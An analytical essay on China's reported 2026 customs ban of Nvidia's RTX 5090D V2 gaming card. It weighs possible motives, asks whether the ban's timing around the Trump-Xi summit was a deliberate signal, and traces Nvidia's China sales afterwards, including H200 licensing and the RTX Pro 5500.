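Software may be a bigger obstacle than speed for anyone switching from Nvidia. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is years behind it. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. It is easier to switch chips for running a finished model than for training one. Developers are also working on compatibility layers for Chinese chips, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

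China does not have enough AI chips. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by late August 2026 and that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. In September, Huawei was limiting exports because it could not meet demand at home, according to a Reuters report summarised in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). TrendForce concludes in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* that the gap between supply and demand is still widening.

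There is no agreed figure for the gap, but the H200 orders give a rough idea of its size. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the two million that Chinese companies had ordered by January would provide more than twice as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026. Some companies may have ordered more than they needed because they expected to receive only part of it, but even half the orders would provide more computing power than everything Huawei can make in the year.

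So the ban can't have sent many buyers to Huawei in 2026. It makes more sense as a long-term measure, because chipmakers are more willing to invest in new production if they expect their foreign competitor to stay out. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that by June the two companies were already on course to dominate China's AI server market.

### No Chinese card for the gamers

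The case for industrial policy is even weaker in gaming. Asia Times names Lisuan Technology and Moore Threads among the companies that could gain from the ban. It says Lisuan's new card, the LX 7G100, is supposed to equal Nvidia's RTX 4080, but also that the RTX 5080 is several times faster than the best Chinese graphics card. These claims can't both be true, since the 5080 is only modestly faster than the 4080 it replaced. The second is more believable, because Mujtaba writes that no Chinese card comes close to the RTX 50 series, and Peddie says Moore Threads trails Nvidia's latest generation in computing speed, memory bandwidth and software.

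A Chinese gamer who can't buy the V2 will therefore probably buy an RTX 5080, so Nvidia still gets the sale. If Beijing wanted to build up Lisuan and Moore Threads, a ban on Nvidia's cheaper models would help them much more, because those models are closer to what the two companies can make.

### A side route to Blackwell

A columnist for Kdnet.net, a news site based in Hainan, gave an explanation that depends less on Chinese supply. In Asia Times's translation, the columnist compared the ban to "cutting off a back channel" that AI developers had used to get Blackwell computing power despite American export controls.

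Beijing has little reason to enforce those controls for Washington, but the V2 also offered a way around China's own guidance. After September 2025, a large technology company that ordered the RTX Pro 6000D would be defying the internet regulator. Ordinary distributors still sold gaming cards in any quantity, and a smaller company that had never been called to a meeting could buy them without disobeying any instruction it had received. Customs can close this route by stopping the cards at the border, because officers do not need to know who would have used them.

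If this was the motive, customs would block cards that are useful for AI and leave the others alone. The RTX 5080 fits that pattern quite well. Its 16 GB of memory is slightly too little for the four-bit version of Qwen3-32B, which the V2 can run. An official who wanted to stop AI companies from stocking up on gaming cards, but still leave gamers something to buy, could sensibly block the V2 and allow the 5080. The 5080 can still run smaller models, so the ban would limit AI companies' use of gaming cards without ending it.

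The main difficulty is that buyers willing to break the rules have better options. The full RTX 5090s and RTX PRO 6000s that TweakTown found on JD.com have more memory than the V2. Blocking the legal card may just send some customers to smugglers.

The route may also have been too small for China to bother blocking. By the measure Epoch AI uses, a V2 is equivalent to about 0.3 of an H100. If AI companies had bought a hypothetical 100,000 V2s, they would have gained the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, or a little over 3% of Huawei's output for 2026. But governments do close small loopholes, particularly when they have told their largest companies to go without.

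### An "insulting" product

HKEPC thought the Chinese government very likely regarded the V2 as insulting. Peddie reports a similar view among industry analysts. They saw the card as a second-rate product sold at a flagship price, and the ban as a matter of national dignity or consumer protection. The Kdnet columnist wrote that China no longer wanted downgraded versions of foreign chips.

This motive is the simplest explanation for the RTX 5080, which Nvidia sells worldwide and did not weaken for China. It also fits the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia made only for China.

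Offence at being sold a weakened chip would not explain why customs reportedly blocked the H200, which Nvidia had not weakened. The V2 had also been on sale for nine months at the same price and with the same 24 GB of memory, so if officials found it insulting, they were slow to act. Gamers had little reason to feel insulted either, since the V2 runs most games about as well as the full RTX 5090.

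Later decisions suggest that Beijing judged chips by how much Chinese companies needed them. Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that by September 2026, when AI firms were short of computing power, officials had signalled that some companies might be allowed to buy a new Nvidia chip for professional workstations. A year earlier, regulators had told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which is also a workstation chip. Resentment may have made the V2 an easier target, but it is unlikely to be the main reason.

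### Dependence on Washington

China also has a security reason to want self-reliance, apart from finding customers for Huawei. Chinese companies lost access to both the H20 and the first 5090D in the spring of 2025, so any that depend on Nvidia chips risk being unable to replace them or buy more.

Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) comes closest to this view. Trivium argues that Beijing now puts self-reliance ahead of getting the controls relaxed, especially where a Chinese alternative exists, even an inferior one. The American controls help self-reliance by forcing companies to work with Chinese chips. Beijing is buying time and can accept the existing controls as long as Washington does not suddenly make them much stricter.

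Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries. Alibaba warned that this could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The new rules came too late to explain the decision in May, but they suggest that the worry was reasonable.

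Dependence is a weak explanation for this particular ban, though. A graphics card keeps working after Washington stops further shipments, unless Nvidia can disable it remotely, which Nvidia denies. Developers are tied to Nvidia mostly by CUDA, which also runs on the second-best card, the RTX 5080. A government trying to break that tie would ban the RTX 5080 too.

Switching to Huawei doesn't remove the dependence on foreign suppliers either. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The 950 relies much more on Chinese factories, but Huawei still can't get enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

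### Something to bargain with

Given the summit, China may also have blocked the card to get a concession from Washington, such as access to better Blackwell chips or looser export controls. Governments often restrict trade for this purpose, and Beijing had complained about the American controls for years.

But a ban works as leverage only if the other side knows what China wants in return. Customs published nothing, and there is no sign that Chinese officials offered to lift the ban in exchange for anything. The card also gave China little to bargain with, because it earned Nvidia little and the US government nothing. The H200, which Beijing was already holding back, would give it far more leverage.

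Trivium China makes the strongest objection. If the controls help Beijing by forcing companies to use Chinese chips, Beijing has less reason to make concessions to have them removed. Beijing might still have had a narrower motive for refusing a weakened card, to encourage Nvidia to lobby Washington for permission to sell something better without Beijing having to ask for anything. But Nvidia was already lobbying for this.

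### The companies that want Nvidia chips

Chinese AI companies bear most of the burden of self-reliance. They compete with American companies that can buy the latest Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. DeepSeek lost time on R2 trying to do what the government wanted.

Each company would prefer that others switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips first. A laboratory that runs its models on Ascend chips is delayed by faults, but Huawei can then fix them, which helps the whole industry. Without restrictions on Nvidia, companies would mostly wait until the Chinese chips were good, and the chips would improve more slowly for lack of demanding users. This is the best economic argument for the restrictions, but it doesn't establish how far they should go. If they go too far, China may fall behind in AI models for the sake of its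 chips.

Alibaba has interests on both sides. It sells its own Zhenwu chips and would gain from weaker competition, but it also trains large models and was among the companies Washington cleared to buy the H200.

Beijing has been looking for a compromise. In July 2026, according to Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?*, it was planning to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Analysts described this as a way to ease the shortage of chips for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries followed in August, though most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

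Case-by-case approval favours large companies with a strong argument for needing a particular chip. The V2 had no such backers, since its buyers were gamers, animators, hobbyists and, by most accounts, AI companies that used whatever chips they could get. ByteDance and Alibaba had more reason to use their influence to get the H200, which is far better for training. Blocking the V2 would therefore have caused Beijing few problems at home, while leaving it on open sale undermined a system in which officials wanted to decide who got Nvidia's chips and why. Closing this way around the approval system is therefore the most convincing of the motives, followed by the long-term promotion of Chinese chips.

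## Was the timing a message to Washington?

China may have banned the RTX 5090D V2 to close a side route to Nvidia's chips, but that would not explain why customs listed it on the day Trump flew home. Some journalists suspected that the date was deliberate. Tom's Hardware wrote that the ban "may be Beijing's signal to the U.S." that China does not need weakened American chips, and The Next Web wrote that the signal mattered more than Nvidia's lost sales. Neither quoted a U.S. or Chinese official saying so.

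The date has three possible explanations. Someone with authority may have chosen 15 May because of the visit. Officials may already have been adding restrictions on Nvidia and seen no reason to wait until Trump left. Or the people who handled the listing may never have connected it with the visit.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A deliberate signal | Washington or Nvidia learns of the ban quickly, takes notice, and has some idea of what Beijing wants |
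| A decision already under way | Similar restrictions from before the visit, and a new one that officials apply in the usual way without publicising it |
| Coincidence | The same routine handling, with Chinese steps falling on ordinary days about as often as around talks |

### Public and private signals

Beijing can easily get other governments' attention when it wants to. Its export controls on rare earths in October 2025 showed that it was willing to use its dominance of the supply as leverage, according to Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026). Another example came in the week of the summit, when news of a visit to Beijing by Vladimir Putin came out just as Trump was leaving, as Ryan Hass points out in the Brookings podcast *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Hass's colleague Patricia Kim took the visit as a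 show of continuity in China's ties with Russia.

The customs listing looks nothing like this, and it was a very poor public signal. Customs published no notice, and no Chinese official commented. The Financial Times reported the ban four or five days later (depending on the time zone), when Trump was back in Washington and both governments were calling the summit a success.

Chinese officials may have leaked the document themselves, which would have let them send a message they could deny, without embarrassing a guest. But reporters had learned of most of China's earlier steps against Nvidia from unnamed sources, and customs had told enough companies about this one that the news could have got out without officials' help. The theory is also hard to test, because its supporters could explain almost any delay as tact.

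Nobody has reported the hour of the listing, although Nagaland Post's *China Bans Nvidia Gaming Chip Hours After Trump’s Visit* puts the ban just after the visit. A listing made while Trump was with Xi would look more like a snub, whereas a later one might mean that officials had tried to avoid one by waiting until he left.

A private signal is harder to rule out, since only Washington or Nvidia would have needed to notice it. A board maker that cannot import Nvidia's card will presumably ask Nvidia about it, so Chinese officials could expect the company to find out within days. HKEPC's claim, quoted by Mujtaba, that the ban surprised Nvidia would be consistent with a warning.

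But a warning needs a clear meaning, and Nvidia could have taken the ban to mean that it should stop selling weakened cards, keep gaming cards away from AI companies, or press Washington for permission to sell something better. No account of the ban mentions anyone explaining which was meant. After the summit Huang told Bloomberg Television, "My sense is that over time, the market will open." He gave no sign that Nvidia had received a warning, though a chief executive trying to win back a market would be unlikely to mention one publicly.

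Chinese companies were the first to hear of the ban, and they may have been the intended audience, if there was one. Huang's late addition to the delegation had raised hopes that Beijing would let in the H200, according to Asia Times. Blocking another Nvidia product would have been a signal to importers not to count on it. Kyle Chan, the technology specialist on the Brookings podcast, thought Beijing wanted to show audiences at home, as well as Washington, that the two countries were meeting as equals. But Chan was explaining why the visiting executives went home with so little, and he did not mention the card.

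If Beijing wanted to show Washington that China could do without Nvidia, the V2 was also an odd product to choose. It had already shown this by holding back the H200, a far more valuable chip. Analysts put Nvidia's potential H200 revenue from China at more than $14 billion a year, Asia Times reported, and Trump himself said on 15 May that China had chosen not to buy it.

One advantage of using a small product as a signal is that it annoys the other side without starting a fight. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, writes in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, that the summit's central purpose was to renew a pledge from Busan, in which each government promised to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation. A ban on a gaming card would not count as one. But for the same reason, senior officials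 might not have thought about the card at all.

Beijing was taking care not to offend Trump. Kim expected it to give Putin a plainer welcome so that Trump would not feel slighted. Jonathan Czin, a former CIA officer now at Brookings, thought China mainly wanted to gain time and relief from American pressure. He thought it expected Xi's planned return visit in September to discourage Washington from new measures. Deliberately snubbing Trump over a graphics card would have risked some of that for little gain.

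### The odds of an overlap

A rough calculation shows how surprising the date should be. The earlier chronology has seven Chinese steps against Nvidia's chips, starting with the H20 summons on 31 July 2025. From that day to 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived, is 286 days, and the visit lasted three. If each step had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance that a particular step would miss a given three-day window is 283/286, or about 99%. The chance that at least one of the seven would land in it is:

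1 − (283/286)⁷ ≈ 7%

Counting the card as an eighth step makes it about 8%. Either figure is low enough to raise suspicion, but it is only the chance of an overlap if the dates were random. To estimate the chance that this overlap was an accident, we would also need to know how often Beijing times such steps as messages, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows that.

The count is also uncertain. Several steps went on for weeks, so a single date for each is partly a guess, and officials may have taken others that went unreported. The Next Web described Beijing's pressure on the largest AI companies as escalating throughout the spring of 2026, a period for which the chronology has no entries. Twice as many steps would double the chance to 14%.

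A bigger problem is that people chose the window after they knew the date. If customs had listed the card a week before Trump landed or a week after he left, commentators would probably still have linked it to the summit. Allowing a week on either side makes the window 17 days long and raises the chance to 35%. Other occasions would have looked just as suspicious, including the Madrid trade talks, the Busan meeting, Trump's H200 announcement and the publication of the January export rule. With five three-day windows, the chance that at least one of the seven steps would fall in one is 31%.

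The timing of Chinese steps is also not random. Washington's decisions often prompt them. For example, Chinese customs had little reason to tell its agents about the H200 until the United States was ready to allow its export. Talks may also prompt them, because officials have to settle their government's policy beforehand. If steps cluster around negotiations for reasons like these, an overlap with a summit becomes more likely even when nobody intends a message. So 7% is a lower bound on the chance of such an overlap, and probably well below the true figure.

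### Earlier steps around talks

The best candidate for a timed message came in September 2025, when China's competition regulator announced its provisional finding against Nvidia while negotiators were meeting in Madrid. The regulator had been investigating for nine months and could have published a week earlier or later. It announced the finding under its own name, and the American delegation could not have missed it.

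News of the order against the RTX Pro 6000D came two days after that announcement, and the order resembles the graphics card's listing much more closely. The internet regulator published nothing, and the companies concerned heard before the public did. The news still affected Nvidia's shares, which were down 3% that afternoon, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). Chinese officials would have known from this that an unpublished measure can make headlines abroad. That makes a deliberate leak in May a little more plausible, but it also shows that such reports were not new.

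China had also acted against Nvidia around an earlier trip by Huang. He attended a supply-chain expo in Beijing in July 2025, and at the end of that month the regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. The South China Morning Post describes the investigation as leading to a de facto import ban. Shortly before the summons, Washington had said that H20 sales could resume, which gave Beijing a reason to act in July regardless of who was visiting. The timing of the two Chinese steps may therefore not reflect a habit of acting around Huang's trips.

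Friendly meetings have not stopped the restrictions either. Xi and Trump agreed to a trade truce in Busan in October 2025, and in early November Reuters reported that regulators were barring foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Beijing seems to have seen no contradiction. The truce covered what each country would sell to the other, and China did not promise in it to buy Nvidia's chips.

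Governments sometimes delay a measure for the sake of diplomacy. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes one case. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against American phone networks, because officials feared for the trade deal. Chinese officials could have delayed the V2 listing in the same way, for a week or so, with almost no downside. Presumably no senior official knew about the listing, or none thought a delay worth the trouble. But governments don't always wait. Washington tightened its own chip rules in the week of Trump's next trip to China, in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's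 visit to China* (2026).

All this makes it by far most likely that the decision was already under way. The H20 and H200 were on the customs list before the V2, as Zakomoldina noted, so officials were extending an existing measure to one more product. They did it quietly and through the usual channels. This explanation is hard to distinguish from pure coincidence, because the difference lies in what officials were thinking. Almost everyone working in the Chinese government that week must have known about the visit. A customs clerk might easily not have connected it with a graphics card, but whoever gave the order probably had more reason to.

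### The summit's silence on chips

Most of the specialists who wrote about the summit did not discuss the card, and some had no chance to. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, published its main analysis on 15 May, before anyone outside the trade knew about the listing. The Brookings scholars recorded their podcast on 19 May, the day the story broke, and CSIS published a day later. Fudan University's researchers had until 25 May and wrote at length about chips, but also left the card out. The specialists' comments on Beijing's attitude to Nvidia are useful background, but they are not evidence that any of them saw the ban as a signal, or that they had considered the idea and rejected it.

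*Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, supports Trivium's view that Beijing no longer puts relief from American controls first. It attributes the silence on chip controls partly to China's reduced urgency as it speeds up its drive for self-sufficiency. On this reading, chips were missing from the agenda because Beijing had little to ask for. A ban on the V2 would be part of the same policy and could be explained without a message to Washington.

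Williams and Badgi were more struck by the silence, because Huang was there and the H200 dispute was so prominent. They blamed the dispute on the Chinese Communist Party's restrictions on purchases. But they also argued that technology disputes are badly suited to meetings between leaders, which tend to put appearances ahead of substance. If so, the silence is weaker evidence of either side's priorities than Trivium and MLex suggest, because two leaders who want a friendly meeting have good reason to leave their most difficult subject to others.

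The Fudan researchers wrote that Washington was moving from blanket restrictions to selective approval, and that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market. They argued that buying the H200 while Washington took a share of the revenue and tested the chips on American soil would mean recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. That argument only partly applies to the V2. American limits had shaped its design, but Washington took no share of its sales and the chip was not sent to an American laboratory.

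Those who did write about the card disagreed on what the ban meant. Trivium China returned to the ban on 21 May and noted that Huang had been in Beijing on the day of the listing. Semafor saw it as a sign of Beijing's determination to make its own advanced chips, and mentioned Huang's trip only to add that the decision was a blow to Nvidia. Peddie warned corporate technology buyers of a "new and unpredictable layer of trade friction" coming from Beijing. The friction was unpredictable, since importers had no published rule to consult, but it was hardly new after ten months of Chinese restrictions on Nvidia.

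### Was Beijing in the stronger position?

The talk of a signal reflects a larger claim that bargaining power had moved from Washington to Beijing. For three years China had complained about the United States withholding chips, but now the roles seemed to have reversed. IntelliNews' *Washington approves Nvidia sales as Trump visits Beijing* (2026) reported Washington's clearance of ten Chinese buyers for the H200 on the first full day of the visit, but no chips had arrived.

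Hass went furthest on the podcast, arguing that the United States had typically set the agenda until this trip and could no longer claim to do so. Chan said that Beijing felt it had substantial leverage and didn't need to "give a win". Others had reached similar conclusions beforehand. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summit* (2026) lists a 13 May commentary by Henrietta Levin titled "America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China". DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, had noted that Beijing responded to the American offer of H200s by restricting imports of them, but DGAP still expected the summit to ease tensions over chips.

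China had been moving away from Nvidia for some time. In mid-2025, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Domestic companies supplied more than 41% of AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced a shift to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States, the South China Morning Post reported.

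John Lee's *After the Trump–Xi Summit, China, Not America, Is on the Back Foot* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party had been promoting a story of American decline and that Xi wanted the meeting to look like part of it. If Lee is right, a show of indifference to Nvidia's chips could also be meant to support that story.

A simpler objection is that Beijing could refuse weak chips and still want better ones. Suppose it would most like Nvidia's best chips without conditions, would settle for Chinese chips plus a controlled supply of H200s, and would least like to depend on weakened products that Washington can cut off. It would then have acted just as it did in May. Washington could have tested whether Beijing wanted Nvidia's chips only by offering the best ones without conditions, which it never did.

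CEIAS, a Central European think tank, argued that the Trump administration had not significantly relaxed its controls in practice, and that H200 sales were unlikely to do much for China's AI efforts. The first claim helps correct the impression that Washington was pressing chips on a reluctant customer. The second looks wrong. If the ten cleared companies had bought their full allowance of 750,000 H200s, they would have gained about 85% as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. Beijing's willingness to forgo that much computing power is better evidence of how much it will give up for independence than of how little it needs the chips.

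Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's leading chips. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that dealers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million in November 2026 for a server with eight of Nvidia's banned chips. That was at least five times the American price of $500,000 to $600,000, and up from $2 million in Shenzhen two months earlier. *Huang ist zurück bei Nvidia*, AZ Online's German version of a Telegraph article, also describes China as having long coveted these chips. The Shenzhen prices date from half a year after the summit, when supplies may have been tighter, but Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s before the summit.

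Companies and the government can want different things, and the government itself was divided. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, described a contest between security hawks, who would accept American chips only as a stopgap, and officials more concerned with development. Beijing had slowed earlier H200 purchases while this debate went on, so some of what looked like confident refusal may have been indecision. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS added in the same forum that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and that Chinese leaders may find it harder to accept dependence on the island than on Nvidia.

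Much of whatever leverage Beijing had probably came from rare earths. Chan listed long-term supplies of rare earths and magnets among the things American companies wanted but did not get. China could risk disappointing Nvidia partly because so many other American companies needed Chinese minerals, regardless of how good Huawei's chips were. Turning away the V2 shows even less about China's strength, because the card was worth so little to either country that a much weaker government could have banned it too.

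## What happened to Nvidia's business in China afterwards?

Nvidia published record results on 20 May 2026, the day after the Financial Times reported the ban. Revenue for the quarter to 26 April was $81.62 billion, 85% more than a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast about $91 billion for the next quarter. In making that forecast, Nvidia assumed it would sell no data-centre computing chips to China (Nvidia, 2026).

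That assumption did not cover gaming cards, and the announcement did not mention the RTX 5090D V2. It also gave no separate figure for gaming revenue, which Nvidia had just started counting as part of "edge computing". That whole category brought in $6.4 billion, compared with $75.2 billion from data centres.

Nvidia's shares fell slightly after the results, even though revenue beat the roughly $78.9 billion that analysts had expected, according to the financial news site Parameter. The ban probably didn't cause the fall, because the story was already a day old and investors had far more important figures to react to.

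### What the card was worth

Nvidia has never said how many V2s it sold, so estimating its revenue from them means guessing both the number of cards and its revenue per card. The revenue per card might be $1,500, since the list price of about $2,500 also covers sales tax, the shop's margin and the board maker's costs and profit.

| V2s sold per quarter | Nvidia's revenue from them | Share of edge computing revenue | Share of total revenue |
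|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $45 million | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | $150 million | 2.3% | 0.18% |
| 300,000 | $450 million | 7.0% | 0.55% |

Nvidia's revenue was about $900 million a day, so the middle estimate equals four hours of revenue. The highest estimate is probably too high, since it would mean one model sold in one country brought in 7% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from gaming and workstation products. The real loss would also be smaller than the card's sales, because some gamers would buy an RTX 5080 instead.

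The forecast had a margin of plus or minus 2%, or $1.8 billion. Nvidia would have had to lose sales of 1.2 million V2s in a single quarter for the ban alone to reduce revenue by that much. Revenue for the quarter to July was $96.2 billion, well above the top of the forecast range. Nvidia then forecast $108 billion for the following quarter, again assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

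The H20 had been a much larger business for Nvidia, with sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter when Washington restricted it, about 30 times the middle estimate for the V2.

### "Largely conceded"

On 18 May, Huang said he expected the Chinese market to open over time. That is hard to reconcile with his statement on 20 May that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei.

Huang could believe both statements, since the first was a prediction and the second described the present. The second better matched Nvidia's financial accounts. Huang also told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Both statements suited Nvidia too, because the hopeful prediction avoids offending Beijing and the gloomier statement supports Huang's argument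 to Washington that export controls hand customers to a Chinese competitor.

Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to take over Nvidia's customers, though "conceded" suggests that it had. Many of those customers were still trying to buy from Nvidia and had some success over the next six months.

### The H200 in Hong Kong

The Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 sales from May to early November. The US had licensed about ten buyers by the time of the summit, but each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that Nvidia had shipped only a very small quantity under the licences.

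Beijing began to relax its position that month, when officials told selected companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and that officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

Two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by 19 August. Washington allowed each company up to 100,000, according to the newspaper, though Reuters' sources had put the limit at 75,000 in May. Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips to stay off the mainland and was directing buyers to Hong Kong.

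Hong Kong was a poor place to put the H200s because it lacked the electricity to run them. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so half a million would need 350 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to be shipped to the mainland. That figure came from two unnamed people cited in its article, which AsiaOne republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the price reported in January, the stockpile was worth about $16 billion. Its total computing power was about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expected from all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

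Prices on the mainland reflected strong demand for these chips. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars it from selling to China, cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million), close to the prices the Washington Post found in Shenzhen.

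The price of an H200 server had tripled, according to one person's account of an unofficial market, which is not a reliable price index. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused just across the boundary. Neither a shortage at Nvidia nor a lack of American licences explains this very well; the missing step was permission to bring the chips in.

### The RTX Pro 5500

Xi made his return visit to the United States in September. Huang sat at a table with him and Trump at the White House, according to the Taiwanese news site SETN. Reports then appeared that China would let its technology companies buy a new Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500. Regulators had blocked another Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000D, in 2025.

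China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies how many RTX Pro 5500 cards they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). Officials also told some companies of plans to approve purchases, according to an article in The Information cited in Stan's *China may let Alibaba, ByteDance buy Nvidia’s RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The government published nothing about these plans, as with most of the earlier restrictions.

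In response, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards by 20 October, at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers had passed six million cards by then. In September, ByteDance alone had reportedly wanted one million.

The three companies' orders were worth more than $35 billion, about twice Nvidia's revenue from China in the fiscal year to January 2025. But Nvidia told partners that it could not guarantee to fill them, and one of Reuters' sources said that partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had ordered. Another said that Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, which is half the number China had ordered.

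The estimates had worsened by November, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a report that put the share at about 1%.

| Share of six million cards delivered | Cards | Revenue at $11,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60,000 | $0.7 billion |
| 5% | 300,000 | $3.4 billion |
| 10% | 600,000 | $6.8 billion |

Customers often order more than they need when they expect rationing, so the real demand is probably below six million. But even a tenth of these orders would be a large purchase of a card not designed for data centres.

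Nvidia's production limited sales of this card. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its capacity at TSMC from 2027 for Rubin, its next data-centre platform. Nvidia blamed "outdated" American restrictions. Those restrictions explain why so many Chinese companies wanted the card, since they could not buy Blackwell data-centre chips, but not why Nvidia planned to make so few.

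Chinese companies' attitude to weaker products had also changed. In 2025 they had shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D because they hoped Washington would soon allow sales of a better chip. Two of the sources said this hope had faded, while computing power was still scarce.

By early November, a different obstacle was holding back each of Nvidia's main products for China:

| Product | Rough price | Washington's position | Beijing's position | Main limit on sales |
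|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D V2 | $2,500 | No licence needed | Reportedly banned | Beijing, if the ban was still in force |
| RTX Pro 5500 | $11,400 | Complies with export controls | Approval reportedly planned | Nvidia's production |
| H200 | $27,000 | Licences for approved buyers | Case-by-case approval | Beijing |
| B300 (Blackwell data-centre chip) | $40,000 | Barred | No decision needed | Washington |

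The companies planned to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference. In July, only two months earlier, officials had wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for that work. SETN expected the card to put heavy pressure on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, so Beijing would be exposing Huawei to competition if it approved the card.

This makes the ban on the V2 look less like just an attempt to protect Chinese chipmakers. Like the RTX Pro 5500, the V2 was most useful for inference, but anyone could buy it in a shop. The buyers of the RTX Pro 5500 are large companies that had to tell a ministry how many they wanted. The government may therefore have objected mainly to purchases it could not supervise. Or the shortage may have worsened since May and officials may have become less strict in general.

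The approvals are also still only reported plans. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, so the approvals won't be tested until the cards reach Chinese customs.

### The American rule of 16 November

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could legally buy the chips and let a Chinese company train a model on them over the internet. No chip entered China, so neither Chinese customs nor the American limits on shipments to China stopped this.

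Nvidia acted against this business before Washington did. In July it cut the number of authorised customers in Asia, and by November it was cracking down on cloud companies abroad that rented its chips to Chinese customers, as Downing reported.

On Monday 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on the same subject. The Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes its two main requirements. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must identify the end users of their chips. Exporters need additional licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

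The rule took effect at once. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) calls it an "interim final rule", which means the government can enforce it first and revise it later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026).

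The rule also eased some restrictions. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), it repealed a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration, which the Commerce Department had already said it would not enforce, and exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance is a social media company, but the exemption evidently did not reassure Alibaba, which warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad.

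The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) said the rule would probably hurt Chinese companies that train their models in places like Malaysia and Thailand. They needed Nvidia's best chips most for training, and they could rent them abroad but not import them freely.

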